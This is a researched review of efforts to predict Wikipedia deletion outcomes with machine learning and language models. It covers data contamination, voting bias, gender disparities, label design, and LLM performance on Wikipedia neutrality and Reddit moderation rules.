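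They reported far higher scores for other kinds of deletion. Precision was 98.6% and recall 97.5% for speedy deletion, and 98% and 71% for proposed deletion, which is the uncontested route. These tests contained many easy cases. One new page they collected described a mythological race of trombones that hoped to evolve into a superior race, and another was about a teenager's defunct summer car wash. The program mostly had to tell deleted articles from surviving ones that nobody had nominated, whereas in the AfD test, editors had doubted the surviving articles enough to nominate them too.

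Many of the surviving articles were also much older than the deleted ones, so they had more revisions, links and categories. To address this, Gelley and Suel ran a separate test on only newly created articles. The program was still right about 95% of the time, but it was right 92.8% of the time when it used only measurements of the article's creator. Experienced editors usually know which subjects will be accepted, so their history is a good predictor, but an agent that relied on it would be judging the author rather than the article. A first-time editor who wrote about a plainly notable scientist would start at a disadvantage.

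Gelley and Suel found that deleted articles contained more verbs, perhaps because people use active language to promote unimportant subjects. But they acknowledged that editors might also be deleting articles that look promotional without properly checking the subject. A program trained on the editors' decisions would then repeat the mistake. Article authors who learned which measurements mattered could also change their wording to pass without finding better sources.

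### What a model may have seen before

Because the public can't see deleted articles, Gelley and Suel had to save nominated ones before anyone deleted them. For speedy deletion, they checked Wikipedia's list of candidates every 12 minutes.

The missing text also makes it difficult to test modern language models on past cases. Their training data normally includes Wikipedia, so it probably contains the full text of articles that survived, while deleted articles are probably missing or appear only in copies on other sites. If a researcher gives a model an article's title and asks whether editors kept it, the model may do well simply because the surviving articles were in its training data, even if it has learned nothing about the discussion or the notability guideline.

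The discussions are public too, and each finished page states the result near the top, so a model may have been trained on the exact page used to test it. Mayfield and Black acknowledged that BERT's training data might include text from their collection, but they expected the effect to be tiny and didn't investigate it. They were probably right, because their model was small and only turned comments into embeddings. A much larger model can memorize far more, and one with web access can look up whether the article still exists.

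A fair test on past cases needs the version of each article that existed at nomination. Using the current version of a surviving article would introduce another error, because editors often improve an article during its discussion and may continue for years. The model's input would then include references that the voters never saw, and good referencing would usually indicate that an article had survived.

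### The missing tests of recent models

A search found no published tests of 2025 or 2026 frontier models on AfD outcomes. The GPT-4o result is therefore the most recent for a leading general-purpose model, although GPT-4o is more than two years old. Current models would very likely predict the rare outcomes better, since they are better at following detailed instructions and can read much longer discussions. However, there is little room to improve on the common outcomes when the votes are visible.

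Anecdotes about newer models are weak evidence. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reports that in 2025 Wales used ChatGPT to help review an article and thought it could be helpful, while editors replied that its answer was full of mistakes. This was one answer from one model, in a case that nobody had chosen to be representative.

### A test that would isolate judgment

A better test would give an agent the information a careful editor has before anyone votes. For each newly nominated article, researchers would save the text, the cited sources and a fixed set of search results on the day of the nomination. They would remove the creator's name and history. They would also leave out the nominator's statement, at least in the main version of the test, because it may contain the winning argument. The agent would then predict the outcome and explain which sources count towards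 notability and why.

All the discussions would have to begin after the model's training data ends. An old article might still be in that data, but this would no longer reveal the outcome, because every article in the test existed when somebody nominated it for deletion. The simplest safeguard is to record the predictions before the first vote. In *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), for example, ten AI assistants each forecast the entire football World Cup before it began, under the same conditions. Their final ranking depended heavily on how the scoring treated the knockout stage, which is a good reason to fix the scoring rules for a Wikipedia test in advance.

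A test should score divided cases separately from the rest. Otherwise a program that recognises obvious advertising could get a high average while doing no better than chance on the cases that need judgment. Mayfield and Black proposed studying ties and overruled majorities separately. At the 2021 rate of almost 22,000 discussions a year, and if the older proportions still hold, a month would supply about 140 ties and 90 overruled majorities. With 230 cases, the margin of error on an accuracy score would be about six or seven percentage points, so the test would need to run for several months.

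In these cases it would be better to ask the agent for a probability of deletion than a verdict. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted here as 1 if the article is deleted and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a 60% chance of deletion scores 0.16 if editors delete the article and 0.36 if they don't. One that gives 95% scores almost 0 if they delete it and 0.90 if they don't. This rewards an agent for recognising that a case is close.

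The agent's scores would need to be compared with past deletion rates for each type of subject, which would show how much the agent gains from reading the sources. They would also need to be compared with the scores of experienced editors who judge the same saved material alone, without seeing the discussion. If these editors match the eventual outcome in only 65% of divided cases, it would be unreasonable to expect 90% from an agent. Other editors could mark all the explanations blind, as the physicists did with Collins's answers.

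Researchers could also take a real deletion case about a small company and prepare two versions that differ in one fact: in one version, the company paid for its only detailed profile. Editors would first confirm that the payment should affect the outcome. An agent that had learned only that articles about small companies are usually deleted would give both versions about the same chance of deletion. An agent that understood why editors require independent sources would give the version with the paid profile a higher chance.

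## Learning from a record that is biased, changing and disputed

Researchers who score predictions of deletion outcomes treat the closer's decision as the correct answer, so a model trained on those decisions will reproduce their faults. Some decisions may have depended on who happened to vote first, and others followed a standard the community has since changed. When the vote was close, there may not have been a correct answer to learn.

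### Early votes

Deletion discussions tend to end the way they begin. In *Beyond Notability*, Taraborelli and Ciampaglia (2010) found that when one kind of vote was unusually common at the start of a discussion, the same was usually true near the end. This pattern is called herding, because later voters seem to follow earlier ones. Mayfield and Black found the same pattern in their larger collection. When the first vote was Delete, editors deleted the article 84.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% across all discussions. When the first vote was Keep, the article survived 62.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% overall.

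As with their forecasts, Mayfield and Black can't tell whether early voters influence later ones or whether both are reacting to the same article. Taraborelli and Ciampaglia's result has the same limitation.

*Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates* (Wang, 2023) measured how often each vote in almost 384,000 discussions agreed with the majority of the votes before it. If people follow the crowd, agreement should rise as the crowd grows. The preliminary results were mixed, with some signs that agreement fell instead, especially in longer debates.

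Agreement would also rise even if editors didn't follow earlier votes. Suppose 80% of the editors who look at an article would vote Delete, and every editor votes without reading the discussion. The second vote would match the first 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The fourth would match the majority of the first three about 74% of the time, and the figure would approach 80% as more people voted. The opposite pattern in long debates is just as hard to interpret, since many debates are long because people kept disagreeing.

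There is some evidence that an early lead isn't decisive. According to Big Think's summary of a project that visualised deletion discussions, most decisions to delete were nearly unanimous, but many Keep decisions came from discussions that had leaned towards deletion. Since closers almost never overrule a Delete majority of two or more, most of those discussions probably shifted towards Keep or ended close to a tie.

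If herding is real, its effect on training depends on who votes early. If the early voters were a random selection of editors, they would push some discussions one way and some the other, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples could average out most of the noise. But if strict editors always reach articles about companies first, their preferences would push every company discussion in the same direction, and more data wouldn't correct that bias.

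An experiment could separate the two explanations. Wang proposed showing people versions of the same debates with the language changed but not the votes. To test for herding, researchers could show two groups of editors the same article and sources, with three early Delete votes for one group and three early Keep votes for the other. If the groups then voted differently, it would be better to train models on votes from editors who couldn't see how others voted. Those editors would still need to see any sources that other participants found, because changing one's mind after reading a good source isn't herding.

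### Which articles editors nominate

A model that learns from Articles for Deletion (AfD) is trained only on articles that somebody wanted to remove. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) traced 1,975,779 biographies on the English Wikipedia up to November 2023 and matched 84,366 of them, about 4%, to a deletion discussion, which leaves the other 96% without a verdict.

Training only on nominated articles is fine for a model that judges nominations, but it's a serious problem for one that decides what to nominate. Editors deleted about half of the nominated biographies in Huq and Ciampaglia's data, and a model that applied the same rate to all biographies would flag close to a million pages. Treating every article without a nomination as acceptable would avoid this, but it would train the model to treat neglected pages as meeting the standard.

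Even the share of nominated biographies that editors keep is uncertain. It is 43% by Huq and Ciampaglia's figures, but Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, reports 19% for January 2017 to February 2020. One reason for the gap is that Huq and Ciampaglia count withdrawn nominations and discussions without consensus as Keep. They also identified people through Wikidata, so they probably missed many deleted biographies whose subjects it doesn't list. Models trained on the two collections would learn very different base rates for keeping a biography.

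Researchers could remedy this by asking experienced editors to judge a random sample of all articles, including those that nobody has nominated. Most of these articles would be easy to judge, so much of the volunteers' time would be wasted. Researchers could instead sample doubtful-looking articles ten times as often as others and give each one a tenth of the weight when estimating overall rates. They would still need a way to decide which articles look doubtful. Past nominations are the obvious guide, but using them would make the sample partly reflect which articles editors had chosen to nominate.

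### Gender and race

Tripodi studied 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion over 38 months. Women were the subjects of 17% to 18% of biographies on the English Wikipedia in that period, but of more than 25% of those nominated. Of the nominated biographies, 25% of those about women ended in a Keep decision, compared with 17% of those about men. Tripodi treats each Keep as a sign that the nominator misjudged the person's notability, and concludes that this happens to women more often. Volunteers who write about women told Tripodi that they have to watch new articles constantly in case someone nominates them.

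Bayer (2021), in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility*, objects that a raw difference in rates doesn't prove bias. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. A closer analysis found a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Bayer also argues that the Keep rates can be read either way. Tripodi found that editors deleted women's biographies less often than men's, but other researchers would have counted a higher deletion rate as bias against women.

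Whether a subject is alive could play the same role at AfD as department did at Berkeley. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, women are 24.9% of living subjects but only 11.9% of historical ones, and editors nominate historical figures for deletion much less often. So even if nominators ignored gender, women would make up more of the nominated biographies than the 19.8% they make up of all biographies.

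Huq and Ciampaglia took this into account with a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for studying how long people survive. Here "survival" means going without a nomination. The model estimates the rate at which articles of age *t* receive one:

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

λ₀(t) is the baseline rate at that age, and each β measures how much a characteristic X, such as being a historical figure, raises or lowers it. Because the model compares articles of the same age, it also allows for the fact that many biographies of women are new. The coefficient for women was 0.23, and exp(0.23) is about 1.26, so editors nominated women's biographies at a rate 26% higher than men's. For historical figures the coefficient was −1.59, which means a rate about 80% lower than for living people, though historical women had less of this protection than historical men.

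This is much stronger evidence than the raw percentages, but it doesn't show why editors nominate women's biographies sooner, because the model doesn't account for the quality of the articles or their sources. One editor who commented on Bayer's review blamed campaigns in which novices write many biographies of women, often of people who don't meet the guideline. Huq and Ciampaglia's data also omit 68% of the articles ever nominated at AfD, and some of those were surely biographies.

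A model that learns from past nominations which biographies to nominate for deletion may flag women's more often, whether the original cause was prejudice or inexperienced authors. A model trained on what happens after nomination could have the opposite bias, because editors deleted 52.4% of the nominated biographies of men and 45.9% of those of women.

Mayfield and Black's two labels, Keep and Delete, also hide merges and redirects, because both count as Delete. Huq and Ciampaglia found that when editors merged or redirected a woman's biography, the destination was an article about a man in about 20% of cases, while fewer than 2% of the men's biographies went to an article about a woman. They repeatedly shuffled the destinations at random and found that the larger number of articles about men couldn't explain the difference. A model trained on only the two labels couldn't learn this pattern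 from them.

The evidence on race is weaker. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, studied 843 academics whose biographies editors nominated for deletion. They scored each person's online presence, mainly from mentions in the news. White men whose biographies survived scored significantly higher than white men whose biographies were deleted. They found no significant difference for white women or academics of colour, and concluded that editors apply the notability standard unequally.

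XOR'easter and Bayer (2023), in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, point out that editors don't judge academics this way. The guideline for academics has eight criteria, starting with how often other researchers cite their work, and editors advise one another not to count search results. The sample also contained only 69 women of colour, compared with 419 white men, so a real difference in the smaller group could easily fail to reach significance. The gap between the typical scores of kept and deleted biographies was in fact larger for women of colour than for white men.

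These objections leave open whether race affects deletion. The same problems make it hard to check whether a model treats two groups equally. Researchers need a measure of notability that doesn't come from the decisions they suspect of bias, and a count of news stories is a poor substitute for an editor's reading of the sources.

Researchers could avoid this difficulty by giving a model two versions of the same biography that differ only in the subject's name and pronouns. If the predicted chance of deletion changes, the model is using gender. Passing this test would be reassuring but not sufficient, because a model could still penalise career patterns or kinds of source that are more common among women. Huq and Ciampaglia suggest giving articles more time to develop before anyone nominates them for deletion. An agent could easily be programmed to wait, but advertisements and hoaxes might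 then stay up for longer.

Correcting for a bias also requires knowing that it's still there. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 5,825 biology professors at major American research universities. The women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Members of Women in Red, a volunteer project to write about women missing from Wikipedia, had created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. The review also covers a study of 1,839 professors in Germany, which found that women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have a biography on the German Wikipedia.

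The American women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, which Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar take as a sign that the bar is now higher for men. The difference could equally reflect who volunteers choose to write about, since most biographies never go through a deletion discussion. Either way, a developer who adjusted a model in 2026 to undo the imbalance of 2015 would make the wrong correction for this group.

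### A moving standard

Voting at AfD has also changed. Mayfield and Black found that delete votes fell from 64.1% of all votes in 2006 to 47.0% in 2013. The share then recovered slightly and settled below its earlier peak. Participation also fell from its 2006 peak of 6.9 votes per discussion.

These figures could mean that editors became more generous, but they could also mean that the nominated articles improved. For example, editors may have started using quicker procedures to delete obviously bad articles. The cases left at AfD would then be more evenly balanced and attract fewer Delete votes, even if editors' standards hadn't changed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask today's editors to judge old articles without seeing the original result. Only administrators can read the deleted articles, so they would have to take part or give permission.

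The usual remedy for drift is to give recent examples more weight. If a discussion's weight halves every two years, one from ten years ago counts for 1/32 as much as one from today. This works for gradual shifts in opinion but not for sudden changes. After the 2017 ruling on secondary schools, a discussion from the previous month was already out of date on that point, while a ten-year-old discussion about a village may still be a good guide. Discounting older discussions heavily also leaves very few examples for rare subjects.

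Another approach is to look up relevant cases when they're needed. Chen and Zhang call their version case law grounding, after the way courts use precedents. Before deciding a new case, a person or a language model sees similar past cases and their outcomes, and reasons from them. In Chen and Zhang's experiments, which did not involve deletion discussions, this brought the decisions of both people and a language model closer to those of the group they were supposed to represent.

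Basing recommendations on similar past cases appeals for Wikipedia mainly because editors could inspect the precedents behind each recommendation. They could also withdraw a set of outdated cases at once without retraining the model. The search for similar cases is the weak point. Two articles about small software companies may look almost identical even though only one company paid for its magazine profile, and a search that matched on wording would treat them as equivalent. Precedents also carry over any bias in the original decisions.

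### Decisions that editors later reversed

Some decisions were mistakes, and removing them before training would help. Lam and others looked for such mistakes in 158,000 discussions from 2005 to 2009. They counted a deletion as poor if somebody later recreated the article, and a Keep as poor if a later nomination for deletion succeeded. According to Mayfield and Black's summary of the results, larger groups made better decisions, and biased administrators could make decisions worse.

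The great advantage of using reversals is that the community itself supplies the correction. But a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. Editors deleted an article on the writer Tonya Foster in 2017, and somebody recreated it in July 2020 without complaint. Lemieux and colleagues had used Foster as an example of a scholar with a strong online presence whose page was deleted. XOR'easter and Bayer reply that Foster received an endowed chair in 2020, which greatly strengthened the case for an article. Both the deletion and the recreation may have been right at the time.

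Some editors expect their Delete votes to be reversed later. David Eppstein, a computer scientist who often takes part in discussions about academics, says that "too soon" in a Delete vote means the person may well qualify in a few years. A program that relabelled a deletion as a mistake whenever the article was recreated would count these careful votes as errors.

The measure also misses many mistakes. People will want to rewrite a deleted article about a popular singer, but no one may ever rewrite a wrongly deleted article about a nineteenth-century botanist. Kept articles are easier to challenge because everyone can see them. Recent decisions, whether to keep or delete, have had less time to be reversed. If a developer removed only the reversed cases, the remaining mistakes would be mostly about obscure subjects, for which the model already has the fewest examples.

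Reversals are not rare. While assembling their data, Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 entries that appeared to have been recreated after an earlier deletion, though some may be redirects or articles about another person with the same name. A sensible use of the measure would be to send reversed cases to experienced editors, who could say whether the first decision was wrong or whether the facts or the standard had changed.

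### What a 6 to 5 discussion would teach

Even if the early votes, the nomination and the date of a discussion raise no concerns, a developer still has to decide what the model should learn from it. In a hypothetical discussion about a small theatre company, the first four participants find only event listings and vote Delete. On the fifth day, somebody finds two long newspaper features about the company. Seven more people then vote. Five vote Keep, and two vote Delete because they think the newspapers are too local. The final count is six to five for deletion, and none of the first four has come back.

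The closer's verdict is the most obvious training target, but it's hard to guess in this case. Closers usually follow the majority, but they're most likely to depart from it when the lead is a single vote. A closer could reasonably choose Keep after giving little weight to the first four votes, which didn't take the features into account. Another might find no consensus, and the article would stay by default. If a developer reduces the outcomes to two, no consensus gets the same label as a unanimous Keep, and the model would be given this theatre company as an example of a clearly acceptable subject.

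Training on the majority would give the opposite label, Delete. This method would at least be consistent, since it wouldn't depend on which administrator closed the discussion. But it would give the four votes from people who never saw the best sources the same weight as the others, which the deletion policy tells closers not to do.

The third option is to train on the spread of opinion. The label is then 6/11, or about 55% for deletion. A common way to train a model on such a label is to minimise the cross-entropy, where *q* is the share of Delete votes and *p* is the model's predicted probability:

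L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is Delete (*q* = 1), the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If *q* is 6/11, the loss is lowest when *p* is also 6/11, so the model correctly learns that editors are divided about companies like this one.

Eleven people are a small sample, though. Even if they had been chosen at random from all editors, the share of the community that favours deletion could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 79%. They were not chosen at random, and some may have influenced one another. The votes also mix two kinds of disagreement. The last seven voters disagreed about whether local newspapers are enough, while the first four mostly lacked information.

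The most attractive target is the decision editors would endorse on reflection, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Somebody would have to show all eleven participants the features and ask them again. If the first four accepted the new sources, the count would be nine to two for Keep. The model would learn that two long features can save an article on a theatre company from deletion, which it couldn't learn from any of the other labels. But the developer can't extract this label from the archive, and four inactive editors may never answer. Editors who do answer may just defend their original votes.

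An easier approximation is to use only the votes cast after the last important source appeared, which in this example gives five to two for Keep. But someone has to judge which source was important, and there are even fewer votes to learn from.

### Asking about facts or about violations

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by collecting facts. People would say whether each source is independent, reliable and detailed, and a program would apply the guideline to their answers. This ought to give the same result as asking people directly whether the article meets the guideline.

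In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that it often doesn't. They invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts.

Participants in the descriptive condition did not see the rule and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any feature. Another group, in the normative condition, saw the rule and said whether the item broke it, then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

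People who knew they were judging violations found fewer of them than people who judged only the features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63.3% of the meals where people disagreed about the facts. A third group judged the features after learning the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations.

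Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against direct judgments of violations. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding noise to 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, training on direct judgments instead of descriptive labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a much larger model with descriptive labels improved it by only 2.1%.

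They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm somebody. Misjudging whether a dog is "large" does no harm, but misjudging whether it breaks the rules could leave its owner without a home. If editors think the same way, an agent that checked sources against a list and applied the guideline mechanically would be too harsh in borderline cases.

Nobody has tested this at AfD, and the effect could be weaker there. The participants were paid workers applying made-up rules to strangers' photographs, while editors know the guideline and care about the result. Some editors also think that keeping a bad article does more harm than deleting a decent one, so they might favor deletion when in doubt. Still, the experiment is a good reason to train on votes or on direct judgments of whole cases. It also counts against the idea that a "facts only" model would be a neutral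 way to correct biased decisions. Separate answers about each source would still be useful for checking the model's explanations.

### Predicting each voter

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a method that keeps track of who disagrees, which the spread of opinion doesn't show. They applied it to 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time.

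The model predicts how a particular rater would rate a comment, using the comment's text and the rater's identity and background. To decide a new case, a user specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. The program picks matching raters at random, predicts each one's rating and takes the average. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median.

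On unseen comments, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave one answer for everybody. A version that used only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard model was especially poor at predicting Black raters' ratings, with an error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.65 for jury learning.

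Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found among the people who labelled the original data, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments. The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so the user can see how fragile the result is. In the theatre company's case, replacing a single Delete voter would be enough.

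The method suits AfD in one respect, because editors tend to keep their preferences from one discussion to the next. In earlier work, Huq and Ciampaglia sorted editors into strong and weak inclusionists and deletionists, and found that the mix of participants strongly predicted the outcome. A simulated jury could show whether an article was deleted because of its sources or because five strict editors happened to take part.

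Applying this method to AfD raises three difficulties, however. The raters in Gordon and colleagues' data had each judged at least 20 comments, while most people at AfD have made fewer than five contributions, so a program could model the regulars well but almost nobody else. The raters also judged whatever comments they were given, but editors choose their discussions, and somebody who votes only to save articles on railway stations may have different views about companies. Finally, a jury decides by adding up opinions, whereas a closer is supposed to disregard a vote made without a good reason.

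Then somebody has to choose the jury. Few editors state their gender (3% in an early study that Mayfield and Black cite), so a jury could hardly be balanced by demographics. It could have equal numbers of inclusionists and deletionists, but equal numbers aren't obviously fair. Whoever picked the proportions would be setting the threshold for inclusion, and the community would probably want to debate that choice.

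Work from 2025 suggests that disagreement won't necessarily become easier to predict as models improve. The organisers of that year's shared task on learning with disagreements scored systems on how well they predicted both the spread of people's answers and the answers of particular individuals. Separately, Ni and colleagues found that large language models struggled to predict where people would disagree. Training models to reason towards answers that a program can check usually improves their performance, but it made them worse at this task. The models tested are now more than a year old, but the result makes sense because this training rewards finding a single correct answer. A newer model might therefore be better at arguing for Keep or Delete in the theatre company's case but worse at recognising that editors would split six to five.

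### Labels from the editors themselves

Wikibench, a system that Kuo and colleagues presented in 2024, lets Wikipedia editors build their own collection of examples for testing AI. Editors label individual edits, for instance as damaging or not, and can see and discuss one another's labels. The system stores each person's label alongside the group's current consensus label, which editors can change as the discussion continues. In a field trial, participants also refined the label definitions and debated which edits to include.

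A version for notability could address several faults in the AfD archive. Editors could include articles that nobody had nominated for deletion, record their first opinion before seeing anyone else's, and revise it once they had seen all the sources. They could also date each judgment and mark old ones obsolete when the rules change. For the theatre company, the collection would then show how editors were split at first, how they were split in the end, and why the split changed.

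Having volunteers label articles would not remove the problem of who takes part. Those who enjoy labelling may be the same regulars who already dominate AfD, and their agreement could be mistaken for the consensus of the whole community. Labelling articles would also take much more work than labelling edits. A person can often recognise vandalism in seconds, but a fair judgment about notability may need an hour of searching. At that rate, having two editors judge each of 1,000 articles would take 2,000 hours, which they could otherwise spend finding sources for articles at AfD.

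## What models do when given a community's written rules

The simplest way to teach a model a community's standards is to paste the rules into its prompt. This needs no training data, and when a rule changes, only the prompt has to be updated. No published study appears to have tested this method with Wikipedia's notability guideline. The closest evidence concerns Wikipedia's neutrality policy and the rules of Reddit communities.

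### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors, among other things, to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could recognise text that broke this policy. The study first appeared in 2024 and used models from that time. The test texts were passages that Wikipedia editors had changed because they seemed biased, along with the editors' replacements. A model saw one version at a time and labelled it biased or neutral. Half of the 300 versions in each test were biased, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

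The prompt gave a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's own wording, or that wording plus a description of the kinds of biased language in the data. It also included either no examples or ten labelled ones drawn at random from the same topic.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium averaged 58% accuracy. GPT-4 did best, at about 64%, when given Wikipedia's policy and no examples. No model did significantly better with one prompt than with another. Without examples, replacing the minimal definition with the policy raised GPT-4's accuracy by four points and Mistral's by three, but lowered GPT-3.5's by four. With ten examples, all three did slightly worse with the policy than without it. Each score has a margin of error of almost six points, so the policy may have helped a little, but a large benefit would have shown up.

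The policy was probably already in the models' training data, which included Wikipedia. That would explain why pasting it into the prompt changed so little. It would also mean that the models did badly despite having been trained on the rule, its explanations and many of the articles that editors had written under it.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-3.5 labelled too many passages as biased and Mistral too many as neutral, while GPT-4's errors were balanced. Since the prompts and passages were the same, the difference must come from the models. Examples cut the share of passages GPT-3.5 called biased from 83% to 59%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It answered "biased" at roughly the right rate without getting better at identifying which passages were biased. A few examples also did little to improve GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting deletion outcomes.

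Models made many of their errors by relying on emotive words. They easily caught a passage that praised a fictional character's "brilliant demonstration" of a change, but they also wrongly flagged one that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

### Pleasing readers and matching editors

In a second experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to neutralize 200 passages that editors had already flagged as biased. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but those made up only 37% of the words it removed. Editors changed about four words per passage, mostly by cutting, while GPT-4 changed about fourteen and added more than it cut. Under the most restrained instructions, the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' rose to 47%, but it removed only 67% of the words that editors had removed.

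Some of GPT-4's versions were arguably better than the editors'. According to one passage, a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is if anything a stronger claim, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version. In another case, though, GPT-4 replaced "noted" before a photographer's name with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

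The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 American crowdworkers without revealing who had written which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot study that allowed ties, participants rated the two versions comparable in 21% of cases but still preferred GPT-4's overall.

This result shows that a model can satisfy the public while departing from what the community does. The crowdworkers saw a short passage by itself, and smoother grammar may have made it seem more neutral. An editor also has to consider whether the new wording still matches the source, and someone has to check every phrase the model adds. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily wrong, as the clinic example shows, but their approval is poor evidence that GPT-4 had learned the editors' norm. Similarly, the social scientists without a specialist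 background in Collins's test couldn't tell who knew about gravitational waves.

The difference may also come partly from how developers train these models. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings of answers teaches models to write text that people in general like. Wikipedia's editors, a small and unusual group, seem to like it less. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors complained that model output often broke the policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research, and said they reworked it heavily before using it.

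A similar gap could easily arise over notability. Many readers would find an article on a popular local restaurant useful. An agent trained to please them would tend to keep such articles, even when editors could find no independent coverage.

### Rules on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators and its own rules. *LLM-Mod* (Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of nine subreddits and asked it to judge 744 posts. The model passed 92% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43% of those that broke a rule.

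Removed Reddit posts are hard to obtain, so the researchers wrote 47 of the 144 violations themselves and had ChatGPT generate another 61, which they edited. Only two of the nine subreddits supplied both acceptable and violating posts. The two percentages therefore come mostly from different communities, which makes the gap between them less informative.

GPT-3.5 did well when a rule had an obvious verbal cue, such as a ban on "what if" questions about history, but badly when it had to work out what a post's author believed. For example, one subreddit requires people to hold the view they post, but the model approved a post whose author attributed the view to a friend and seemed to disagree with it. When the researchers told the model that a post broke a certain rule, it could consistently identify the offending part. As in the neutrality experiments, it was better at dealing with a known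 violation than at detecting one.

The agent also withdrew its objection to a joke after the researchers, acting as moderators, told it the joke wasn't discriminatory. The researchers were probably right, but an agent that gives in this easily would be a poor participant in a deletion discussion, where several confident editors may have missed the same source.

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's decisions with those of moderators on 95 subreddits. For the median subreddit, GPT-3.5 agreed with the moderators 64% of the time. Moderators had removed 83% of the comments it flagged, but it found only 40% of the comments they had removed. The comments dated from 2016 and 2017, while the researchers collected the rules years later, so some moderators may have been enforcing different rules.

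Accuracy was 82% on a subreddit about movies but only 42% on r/AskHistorians and 38% on r/askscience, where moderators need a good deal of background knowledge. The last two scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because of the sample. The other figures for r/askscience imply that about two thirds of the comments tested there were removals. If removals had made up half the comments, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of about 54%.

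Kumar and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-3.5 released three months apart. Given the same prompts and comments, the newer version caught 40% of removed comments, down from 63%, although its flags were more reliable. An agent's threshold could therefore change when the developer updates the model, even if the community and the agent's operator change nothing.

### What newer models have changed

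*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, on far more communities, using pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits. Both comments in a pair came from the same discussion. A moderator had publicly stated that one broke a rule, while moderators had taken no visible action against the other. The model received all the subreddit's rules and had to choose the broken one or answer that no rule was broken. At best it was right 57.7% of the time, while always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Seeing the surrounding discussion, the original post and who had written what improved its score by less than three percentage points.

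Models may still have improved after GPT-3.5, because this task is harder than sorting comments into acceptable and unacceptable. Subreddits had 7.5 rules on average, so a random guess would find the broken rule about 12% of the time. GPT-5.2 found it 43% of the time. In one example, somebody in a subreddit about Santa Monica told another user "You must work for Dell" and insulted a third person. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the comment as unacceptable, but it got no credit because it chose the rule about respecting others, while the moderator had enforced a local rule against calling people paid shills.

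GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on rules about self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models have learned standards shared by most communities but struggle with local ones. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since the correlation between how widespread a type of rule was and how well models applied it was weak. But the explanation would make sense, because incivility looks much the same everywhere, while "low effort" depends on how much effort a community expects. Wikipedia's "significant coverage" threshold similarly depends on how much coverage its community expects.

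Reddit has begun to use this approach. Android Authority (2026) reports that a new tool, Rules Hub, uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a rule, and that Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities. According to the design company ZURB (2026), one moderator found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, and a Reddit vice president conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing the older filter, which looks for specific words and patterns.

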